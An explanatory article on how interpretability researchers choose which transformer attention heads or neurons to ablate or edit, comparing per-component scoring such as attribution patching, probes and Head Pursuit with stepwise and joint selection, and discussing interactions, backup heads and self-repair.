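# Choosing which model components to edit or ablate: separate scoring and joint optimisation

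## Components, edits and the selection problem

Researchers often change a few parts of a trained neural network to learn which parts produce a behaviour, or to weaken a behaviour such as toxic text or gender stereotyping. A language model can have hundreds to tens of thousands of candidate parts, depending on the kind of part, so researchers have to choose which to change. One approach scores each part alone and takes the highest scorers. Another searches for the set of parts that works best together. The two approaches can select different parts because the effect of changing one part may depend on which others are changed.

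A component here is any part of the network that someone can change on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer.

### How components add up in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model of 2019 that much of this research uses because it is cheap to run, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer:

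stream after layer L = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The attention block of a layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and GPT-2 small has twelve per layer. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms each position separately.

Most code hides the fact that heads are separable. It stacks the result vectors r₁, r₂, … of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix W. But one can cut W into a block of columns for each head, and then, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the product is an ordinary sum:

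W·[r₁; r₂; …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Each head therefore has its own term, and halving or replacing that term does not change what the other heads in the same layer contribute.

The same holds for neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the standard MLP as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream, the b terms are constants and σ is a nonlinear function that acts separately on each hidden number, or neuron. Multiplying by W₂ scales each neuron's column of W₂ by that neuron's activation and adds the results.

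Not all papers count neurons this way. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) does, but in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one coordinate of the MLP's output, after the second matrix. GPT-2 small has 9,216 neurons by their definition and 36,864 by the other, given the usual four hidden neurons per dimension of the stream. "5% of the neurons" can therefore refer to different components in different papers.

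The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, but their effects don't simply add up. A head in layer 3 changes the input to every later layer, and components interact because those layers are nonlinear. A smaller problem is that transformers rescale the stream before each block by a factor that depends on the stream itself, while the equations treat that factor as fixed.

### Ablations and other edits

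Let aᵢ be the output that component i computes from the stream as any earlier edits have left it, and eᵢ the output that the edit would put there. The selection variable mᵢ moves between them:

new output = (1 − mᵢ)·aᵢ + mᵢ·eᵢ

At mᵢ = 0 the component is unchanged, at mᵢ = 1 the edit is complete, and values in between give a partial edit. Yan and colleagues use this formula with eᵢ taken from a second prompt, but it also covers the other cases. The gate gᵢ is the factor that multiplies aᵢ. For an ablation, which removes the component's own contribution, gᵢ = 1 − mᵢ.

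| Edit | Output at m = 1 | Gate at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | average of a over reference inputs | 0 |
| Replacement from another input | a on the other input | 0 |
| Rescaling by c | c·a | c |
| Sign inversion | −a | −1 |
| Added vector v | a + v | 1 |

Papers differ in what a 1 means. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) give each head a mask variable, or gate, that is 1 when the head is kept and 0 when it is removed. Yan and colleagues instead use a variable that is 1 when the component is edited. If a mask from the first convention is used in code written for the second, the code will edit the heads that were meant to be kept.

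Zero ablation is the simplest method to implement but the hardest to defend, because zero has no special meaning in the network. If a head's output normally stays near some constant, later layers have adapted to that constant, and replacing it with zero can act as a strong and unusual signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that the value is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

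Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Replacement inserts its output on one other input, which is either drawn at random (resample ablation) or matched to the original prompt except in a chosen respect (counterfactual ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says the main reason to prefer these methods is that they delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant. If every reference prompt is an English sentence containing two names, the ablated head's output still carries that information but no longer carries which names they are. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation inserts real activations one at a time and averages the effects. A further variant, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024),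 inserts the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

The choice of replacement value changes which components a method selects. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance in transformers required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In convolutional image networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation. The replacement value is part of the problem's definition, so two studies that use different values are solving different problems.

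Other edits keep the component's contribution but alter it. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) inverted the sign of selected heads in the language model Mistral-7B. Inverting eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered its score on quiz questions whose answer is a country. Scores on other questions fell more gradually, and inverting random heads had no significant effect. The same group also rescaled heads to strengthen a concept. Adding a vector relies on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the stream, so that adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction strengthens or weakens the concept in the output. Unlike the edits in the table, a weight update makes a lasting change to the function the component computes.

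Edits can also rescale individual attention weights within a head. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports experiments that multiply the attention from one token position to another by 5 or 50, or switch it off. It set out to replicate a study by Ortu and colleagues, who had, in its words, "somewhat arbitrarily decided" which heads to modify, how many, and by what factor.

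### The problem stated exactly

To do better than that, we need a quantity to maximise. Let f(S), the set effect, be the change in a chosen metric from editing all the components in the set S together. Yan and colleagues give an example on gender bias. The prompt "The technician told the customer that she" has a stereotypical continuation, in which "she" is the customer ("could pay with cash"), and an anti-stereotypical one, in which "she" is the technician ("had completed the repair"). The model's bias is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. The edit replaces the attention weights of the heads in S with the weights those heads have when the prompt ends in "he". Then f(S) is the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, averaged over a dataset. If the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.6 on a prompt, that prompt contributes 0.2.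 For factual knowledge, they use a simpler metric, the drop in the probability of "Apple" after "Steve Jobs was the founder of".

With N components and a budget of k, the problem is:

maximise f(S) over all sets S of components, subject to |S| ≤ k

In terms of selection variables, this means choosing m₁, …, m_N from {0, 1}, with at most k of them equal to 1, so that the metric changes most. (The paper uses ℓ instead of f and S instead of k.) Lowering the metric is the same problem with the metric's sign flipped. The reverse problem is to find the smallest set that reaches a target value.

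The constraint is "at most k" rather than "exactly k" because editing all k components can make the result worse. Across their models, Yan and colleagues found that about half of the heads or neurons raise the metric when edited and the other half lower it.

The mathematics does not determine k, and many studies don't commit to a single value. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, sets the top k heads to zero for every k from 0 to half the total number of heads. At each value, it compares the result with five random draws of k heads from outside the top-ranked sets. This control is sensible, but it can only show that the chosen heads are a better choice than random ones, so a better set of the same size may still exist.

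### A set to remove and a set to keep

The problem above is to find components whose edit changes the behaviour. For example, *Circuit Breaking* (2023) ablates connections between components to remove a behaviour from the model. In much of the interpretability literature, the goal is instead to find a circuit, a small set of components (often with the connections between them) that can reproduce a behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. If K is the set to keep, the edited set S is everything else, and the aim is a small K with f(S) near zero.

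Finding a minimal circuit for a behaviour and finding a set of components whose removal stops it can give different answers. Suppose two attention heads write the same needed information to the residual stream, and either would suffice. A minimal circuit contains only one of them, but the set to remove must contain both, because the behaviour continues if only one is removed.

Although pruning removes components, it belongs with circuit discovery because it looks for a remaining set that is sufficient for the task. Michel and colleagues removed heads to find out how many a model could do without, and cut up to 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% in BERT, which they used for text classification, with no noticeable loss. Yan and colleagues add that circuit studies on small, hand-crafted tasks often have a reference circuit to compare the answer against, whereas a budgeted search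 for the largest effect on a dataset can be judged only by the metric.

### Why nobody tries every set

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Yan and colleagues tested each head singly on a dataset of 44 sentences, which took half a minute on one graphics card, or about a fifth of a second per head. At that rate, testing all 10,296 pairs would take about 35 minutes, and testing all triples would take a little over a day. There are about 8 × 10¹⁴ sets of ten heads, and testing them all would take roughly five million years.

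How fast the count grows with the model depends on what happens to the budget, and Yan and colleagues prove a result for each of the two natural cases. The number of candidate sets is the number of single components, plus the number of pairs, and so on up to sets of size k. If k stays fixed, each term is a polynomial in N, the last has the highest degree, and the total grows as Nᵏ. If instead k is a fixed share α of N, the growth is exponential. For α below one half, the terms shrink at least geometrically as one counts down from the largest, so the largest term sets the rate, and Stirling's approximation for factorials gives that term as proportional to

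2^(N·H(α)) / √N, where H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α)

From one half upwards the total grows as 2ᴺ, the number of all possible sets.

GPT-2 XL, the largest model of that family, has 1,200 heads. Choosing ten heads there instead of in GPT-2 small multiplies the number of possible sets by about two billion, to 1.6 × 10²⁴. Choosing 10% of the heads takes the number from around 10¹⁹ in GPT-2 small to around 10¹⁶⁸ in GPT-2 XL. With a fixed budget of ten heads, the number of sets grows as a polynomial of degree ten, which already gives too many sets to search exhaustively at N = 144. The percentage budget matters more in practice, because researchers usually report budgets as a percentage so that they can compare models of different sizes.

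### Two procedures called greedy

Every practical method therefore examines a tiny part of the space. Michel and colleagues compute one importance score per head, sort the heads, and remove them in that order. They confusingly describe this pruning as greedy and iterative, but they never update the order, so a head's place in it doesn't depend on which heads have already been removed. Their method is ranking by separate scores, or top-k.

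The greedy baseline of Yan and colleagues tests every component and selects the best. It then tests each remaining component together with those already selected, adds the best, and repeats until the budget runs out. For ten heads in GPT-2 small, ranking by direct tests takes 144 runs over the dataset, while this procedure takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 because it rescores the remaining heads after each choice. From here on, "stepwise greedy selection" refers only to this procedure. *Head Pursuit* also uses a greedy algorithm, but only to score each head separately. Basile and colleagues then rank the heads by score and take the top k.

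That leaves three families of method. Separate scoring gives each component a score without regard to which others are selected, and takes the k highest. Stepwise selection builds the set one component at a time, measuring each candidate together with those already chosen. Joint optimisation searches over the selection variables of all components at once, usually by letting each mᵢ take values between 0 and 1 and adjusting them together by gradient descent, so that the update to each mᵢ depends on the current values of all the others.

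## Scoring each component separately

Researchers compute a separate score sᵢ for component i in several ways. Some scores come from carrying out the edit. Others involve neither the edit nor the metric, and it is less obvious why the k highest-scoring components should make a good set.

### Editing one component at a time

The most direct score is the set effect of a set with a single member:

sᵢ = f({i})

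Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the average effect of this replacement over a dataset of prompt pairs, and takes the absolute value of that average to measure the effect's size regardless of direction.

Scoring N components this way on n prompts takes N × n forward passes (runs of the model on one input). This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But Kramár and colleagues also treat each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

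Michel and colleagues ran the test with zero ablation on a translation model that scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed alone, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. The effects of removing each head partly carried over to other text, with a correlation above 0.5 between two test sets.

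They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". A score near zero means only that the model performs about as well without that head when all the others are in place. It doesn't measure the effect of removing several such heads at once.

### Gradients instead of edits

For pruning, Michel and colleagues used a cheaper score. With ξ_h for the gate on the output a_h of head h, the score is the rate at which the loss L, the model's prediction error, changes as the gate moves:

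I_h = E |∂L/∂ξ_h| = E |a_h · ∂L/∂a_h|

Here E is the average over examples, and the second form follows from the chain rule. One backward pass, as in training, gives ∂L/∂a_h for every head, so scoring all heads takes one forward and one backward pass per example. The method then divides the scores in each layer by the layer's norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). This also affects the final ranking, since a head in a layer of weak heads gets a higher score than its gradient alone would give it.

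Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it examples with large positive and large negative derivatives cancel. But it also discards the sign, which indicates whether removing a head would lower or raise the loss. Removing a head moves its gate from 1 to 0, so the loss changes by roughly −∂L/∂ξ_h. If the derivative is 0.3 on every example, removing the head lowers the loss by about 0.3, and if it is −0.3, removal raises the loss by the same amount. I_h is 0.3 in both cases. It is also 0.3 if the derivative is 0.3 on half of the examples and −0.3 on the other half. In pruning, the worst result of losing the sign is that some harmful heads stay in the model. The loss of sign is a serious fault in a search for the largest change in one direction, because about half of the components in the experiments of Yan and colleagues move the metric the other way.

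In the pruning experiments, the number of heads a model could lose depended on the task. On a sentiment task, BERT lost up to 60% of its heads without noticeable harm. The translation model was more sensitive to losing the heads that connect its encoder to its decoder, and its performance collapsed once more than 60% of those were removed.

Michel and colleagues also compared the two scores directly, pruning heads once in order of the gradient-based score I_h and once in order of their single-ablation effects. The gradient order was faster to compute and preserved performance better, even though I_h only estimates what single ablation measures exactly. They do not explain why, but noise is a plausible reason. If 88 of 96 single-ablation effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero, their order is close to arbitrary.

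Attribution patching extends the gradient score to any replacement value. If M is the metric and eᵢ the output that the edit would insert, then

sᵢ ≈ (eᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

For zero ablation eᵢ = 0, and the formula gives −aᵢ · ∂M/∂aᵢ, which is Michel's score with its sign restored. For a pair of prompts, the method needs a forward pass on each and one backward pass, however many components there are. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that, over a whole dataset, the number of passes grows with the number of prompts instead of with prompts times components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same formula to connections between components. Both that work and Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so the problem with signs returns.

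### How far off the gradient estimates are

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a patch is often a large one. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components. First, when a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its inputs barely changes the weights. The gradient is then close to zero, even though the full patch might shift the attention to another token. Second, a component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. A small proportional error in the indirect effect can then make the estimated total far smaller than the true one.

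They correct the first error by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by repeating the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero. They also recommend using the ranking only as a filter, then running real patching on the top-ranked components. This catches false positives but misses important components that the filter ranked low.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the method's errors on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, one head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The overall ranking on this task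 was still good, and attribution patching recovered 95% of the top 20 heads.

Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = eᵢ − aᵢ and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to aᵢ,

sᵢ ≈ δ · ∂M/∂aᵢ + ½ δᵀHδ

The extra term requires one more backward pass for each component that needs it. Most of this curvature arises in the layers after the component, so a correction based only on the component's own activation function made the estimates much worse. With the full term, the error on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large for a second-order expansion. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes its scores with integrated gradients, which similarly average the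 gradient over several points between the two inputs.

A repair that takes less compute uses patterns in the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that many of the remaining errors had the same sign. They measured the exact effects of 256 neurons per layer by patching them. Some were a representative sample, whose median error they added to all untested estimates, and the others were the neurons with the largest estimated effects. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time only on testing the largest estimates. Even a perfect correction would only recover f({i}), the value for one component alone, and they warn that accurate effects for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit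 when one intervenes on many of them together.

A gradient score can also be calculated without including the edit in its formula. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, ranks heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their attention weights, averaged over sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A second ranking averages the squares, and a third combines the two. In each of four models, any two of the top-20 lists shared at least 15 heads, but the choice of edit made a large difference. Zeroing the top 20 heads in GPT-2 lowered the measured gender gap from 15.3 to 10.5 but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, from 71 to 96. Removing only four gender-related directions from each head's output lowered the gap to 9.8 and raised perplexity only to 76.

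Jahan reasonably concludes that the edit deserves as much attention as the ranking. But all three rankings start from the same gradient sizes, so their overlap is weak evidence that the choice of ranking matters little in general. It mattered on BERT, where zeroing the top 20 heads reduced the gap from 46.0 to 20.7 when heads were ranked by average gradient, and to 27.1 when they were ranked by average squared gradient.

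### Direct logit attribution

This score uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The model's last step is a linear map from the stream to logits, one number for each token or class it can output. Take two possible outputs P and N, with weight vectors w_P and w_N. Apart from the final rescaling and constant terms,

logit_P − logit_N ≈ (w_P − w_N) · embedding + Σᵢ (w_P − w_N) · aᵢ

where the sum runs over all heads and MLP blocks. Each component's term is its score. It has a sign, and it costs one forward pass per prompt plus one dot product per component.

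Direct logit attribution scores, unlike the scores from single edits, add up to the output of the unedited model. This doesn't justify choosing the top-k heads, because ablating a head also changes what every later layer computes, and the scores don't include those changes. For example, a head in layer 3 can write information that has no direct effect on the output and matters only because a head in layer 9 reads it. The layer 3 head's direct logit attribution is then close to zero, although removing it could stop the behaviour.

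Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried to improve on this score in a classifier that detects prompt injection, text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input. They multiply the head's projection onto the logit direction by two weights:

S = Δ · C · α

Δ is the direct logit attribution, C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the contributions from all attention layers. Each share depends on how close the smaller vector is to the larger one it helps form. The idea is that a head matters only if it both pushes towards one class and makes up a sizeable part of the stream.

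To check the score, they ablated the six highest-ranked heads under each of three criteria. They did this separately for heads that dominate on correctly detected injections and for heads that dominate on correctly accepted prompts. The table gives the loss in F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms. F1 before ablation was about 0.91.

| Criterion for the six heads | Heads from detected injections | Heads from accepted prompts |
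|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Logit projection only | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Contribution only | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The combined score does best in one column and the plain projection in the other, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either. Bouger and colleagues did not ablate random heads for comparison. They suggest the losses are small because the network is redundant and other heads compensate, but they leave testing this to later work. They also point out that their projection applies the final layer's logit direction to heads in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same information differently.

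### Probe accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a network's internal activations. If it can predict a property of the input from one head's output, the head carries information about that property. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose heads for an edit that makes a model answer more truthfully. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each with a label for true or false, and trained a separate probe for every head:

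p(true) = sigmoid(θᵢ · rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the head's result vector at the last token and θᵢ the probe's weights. The score is accuracy on a fifth of the pairs that they held out from training. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. The cost is one forward pass per pair and one logistic regression per head.

"Inference-Time Intervention" shifts the outputs of the K highest-scoring attention heads along a direction that separates true from false answers. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. The paper has no theoretical argument for the size of K or the strength of the shift, and sets both by trying a range of values.

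The edit worked, but probe accuracy does not estimate its effect, because a head can carry information that no later layer uses. If two heads carry the same information, both get a high probe accuracy and top-k may select both, whereas in single ablation each can look unimportant because the other remains. The ranking also depends on the classifier. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, arguing that more accurate probes lead to a better choice of heads.

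### Head Pursuit: greedy over words, not over heads

The method of Basile and colleagues ranks heads by how well a list of words explains their output. The rows of the unembedding matrix, which maps the final stream to logits, are vectors of the same length as the stream, with one row per token. To find heads for a concept such as countries, they keep only the rows for country names. They collect one head's outputs on n prompts in a matrix H, with each output averaged over the tokens of its prompt, and set the remainder R equal to H. Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm from signal processing, then repeats these steps:

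1. Find the word j whose direction D_j best matches the remainder, by the largest Σₓ |D_j · Rₓ| over all prompts x.
2. Add that word to the list, and fit H again by least squares as a combination of all words on the list.
3. Subtract the fit from H to get the new remainder R.

They typically run 50 rounds. The head's score is the fraction of the variance in H that the final fit explains.

The algorithm therefore chooses greedily among words within a single head. It refits the whole list every round, so it passes over a word that duplicates an earlier one, since adding it would not improve the fit. The heads themselves are scored separately and then ranked, so two heads with identical outputs get identical scores, and top-k can select both.

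The computation needs one forward pass per prompt and some linear algebra per head, with no ablations or gradients. It shares the main gap of direct logit attribution, since it leaves out any output that later layers use but that doesn't point towards the chosen words. Because the score is a fraction of variance, it also has no sign and doesn't depend on the size of the head's output. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes linearity and that a poor word list could bias the selection.

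The baseline in Head Pursuit ranks heads with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector. This is equivalent to a single matching step on a single example. In the quiz experiment on Mistral-7B, inverting the heads chosen by Head Pursuit hurt country questions most. Inverting the logit-lens heads hurt country questions and other questions equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but weren't specific to countries.

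They also inverted heads in Mistral-7B to reduce toxic text, and tested this on RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), two sets of prompts that tend to elicit it. The values below are the number of toxic generations divided by the number from the unedited model. For random heads, they are medians over ten draws.

| Prompts | Heads inverted | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
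|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Head Pursuit beats random heads in all six rows and the logit lens in five. A classifier measured toxicity. Inverting 8 heads had no effect on RealToxicityPrompts by a cruder measure, the frequency of toxic words that were not used to select the heads.

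Adding more heads had uneven effects. On RealToxicityPrompts, going from 16 to 32 heads lowered the count only from 0.67 to 0.66. In a separate experiment on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that describes images, Basile and colleagues multiplied the outputs of colour-related heads by five. Captions contained 1.53 times as many colour words as before with 8 heads, 1.39 times as many with 16, and 2.44 times as many with 32. Adding the second group of eight heads made the effect smaller, although they ranked just behind the first eight.

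### When the top k is the best set

Taking the k highest scores gives the best set if the set effect is the sum of the scores,

f(S) = Σ sᵢ over all i in S

and at least k of the scores are positive. Exchanging a selected component for one further down the list can then never help. The equation doesn't have to hold exactly. If it is off by at most ε for every set within the budget, the top-k set falls at most 2ε short of the best one. Its own effect may be ε below its sum, and the effect of the best set may be ε above its sum.

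Probe accuracies and fractions of variance aren't in the units of the metric, so their sum can't equal a set's effect on it. Choosing the top k components by these scores relies on a weaker condition, that sets with a higher total score also have a larger effect. Strictly, it is enough that no other set within the budget has a larger effect than the top k.

The single-ablation results of Michel and colleagues allow a quick check of whether the effects of removing heads separately add up to the effect of removing them together. In the first encoder layer of the translation model, removing the sixth of the sixteen heads lowered BLEU the most. The separate effects of removing the other fifteen add up to a gain of 0.13 BLEU. But when Michel and colleagues removed fifteen heads together, keeping whichever one worked best alone, the model lost 1.31 BLEU.

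Such a gap can come from the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion. As Zhang and Wang note, patching components i and j together adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to both outputs. No score for i or j alone includes this term, and the number of extra passes needed to compute it for every pair grows with N². An error in the sum does not necessarily change which set ranks highest, but in tests by Yan and colleagues, top-k selection of heads performed worse than methods that evaluate components together, and the difference was greater in larger models.

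## Interactions between components

Two components interact if the effect of editing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The difference is the pairwise interaction:

Δᵢⱼ = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j})

After component i has been edited, editing component j adds f({j}) + Δᵢⱼ, where f({j}) is the effect of editing j alone and Δᵢⱼ is the interaction between the two edits. The edits are redundant when Δᵢⱼ is negative, since the second adds less than it would alone, and complementary when Δᵢⱼ is positive.

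### Four heads and a budget of two

Suppose that editing heads A, B, C and D separately changes the metric by 5, 4.8, 2 and 2. The interaction between A and B is −4.6, and the interaction between C and D is +6. All others are zero, including any among three or four heads. A budget of two allows six pairs:

| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Interaction | Set effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9.8 | −4.6 | 5.2 |
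| A, C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| A, D | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B, C | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| B, D | 6.8 | 0 | 6.8 |
| C, D | 4 | +6 | 10 |

Top-2 selects heads A and B. Together they are worth 5.2, barely more than A alone and less than any other pair. A random pair is worth 7.1 on average. The best pair, the two lowest-ranked heads, is worth 10.

No method can identify C and D as the best pair from the four separate scores alone, because a network without interactions could have the same scores, and its best pair would be A and B. Stepwise selection and joint optimisation both use measurements of several heads together, but neither is guaranteed to find the best pair.

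### The second-order expansion

Write F(m) for the value of the metric at selection variables m. Then f(S) is the value with the members of S at 1, minus the value with every variable at 0. A Taylor expansion around the unedited model gives

F(m) − F(0) ≈ Σᵢ Fᵢ·mᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ·mᵢ² + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Fᵢⱼ·mᵢ·mⱼ

where Fᵢ is the first derivative with respect to mᵢ, and Fᵢᵢ and Fᵢⱼ are second derivatives, the entries of the Hessian matrix. Setting one or two variables to 1 gives

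f({i}) ≈ Fᵢ + ½Fᵢᵢ

f({i, j}) ≈ Fᵢ + Fⱼ + ½Fᵢᵢ + ½Fⱼⱼ + Fᵢⱼ

and therefore Δᵢⱼ ≈ Fᵢⱼ. For ablations, differentiating with respect to the gates gives the same number, because g = 1 − m and the two minus signs cancel.

A gradient score includes only Fᵢ. Scoring a component by editing it alone also includes Fᵢᵢ and the higher powers of mᵢ, but no cross terms, because all other variables stay at 0. A set of k components has k separate effects and k(k − 1)/2 cross terms. Choosing 10% of the heads gives 14 heads and 91 pairs in GPT-2 small, and 120 heads and 7,140 pairs in GPT-2 XL. If the interactions in GPT-2 XL all had the same sign, their total would match that of the separate effects even if each were about a sixtieth as large.

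The exact value of Δᵢⱼ is the average of the cross derivative over all partial edits of the two components, with the other variables at 0:

Δᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²F/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ) dmᵢ dmⱼ

Δᵢⱼ can differ greatly from the Hessian entry at the unedited model. For example, if one head starts to compensate for another only once that other head's output is nearly removed, the Hessian entry can be zero while Δᵢⱼ is large.

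Nonlinear layers are one source of cross terms, but components can also interact without them. Suppose head i writes a number x, head j multiplies it by w, and the metric is the output of j. With gates on both heads, the metric is gᵢ·gⱼ·w·x, which is linear in x but contains the product of the two gates. Ablating j also removes i's contribution to the metric, so ablating both heads has no more effect than ablating either one.

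### Chains and backups

Redundancy and complementarity, as defined by the sign of Δ, describe edits, and the functions of the edited components can suggest the opposite label. For example, two heads might produce an answer with strength 1. The model needs both heads if they form a chain, but either is enough if they back each other up. One can measure the loss from ablating heads in the working model, or the gain from restoring heads after ablating both.

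| Arrangement | Loss from ablating one | Loss from ablating both | Δ for ablation | Δ for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Ablations are therefore redundant for heads that depend on each other and complementary for heads that duplicate each other. In the four-head example, A and B behave like heads that depend on each other, while C and D behave like a head and its partial backup. The signs of these interactions reverse in a search for a circuit to keep, which is why a minimal circuit needs only one of two duplicate heads but the set to remove needs both.

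Interactions can also involve more than two components. If a head has two backups and any one of the three is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but ablating all three stops the behaviour.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-documented backup components are in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

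*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup heads also move names on some ordinary text, without ablation. The backup heads began to move names when they received the residual stream that normally enters the name movers. Both kinds of head may respond to the same signal in the stream, which the name movers usually cancel after moving the name.

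*The Hydra Effect* reports the same kind of response in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. Its experiments ablated a whole attention layer and measured the direct effect of each later layer, which is what that layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Ablating layer 18, for example, made layer 20 contribute much more. In the middle of the network, such responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups arise from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause.

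Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several model families and measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training data, many heads showed partial repair on average. On individual tokens, the amount varied widely and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

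These experiments measure interactions under another name. Take a component j whose output goes straight to the logits, with no later layer in between, and hold the final rescaling fixed. Let dⱼ be its direct effect in the intact model and dⱼ′ its direct effect after the ablation of i. If f is the fall in the logit under zero ablation, then

f({j}) = dⱼ

f({i, j}) = f({i}) + dⱼ′

The difference Δᵢⱼ = dⱼ′ − dⱼ is j's contribution to the repair. If a backup head goes from 0 to 0.3 when i is removed, its interaction with i is +0.3.

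Part of the repair comes from the rescaling itself. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. With s and s′ for the scaling factor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda derive for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel:

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · change in direct effect

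Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

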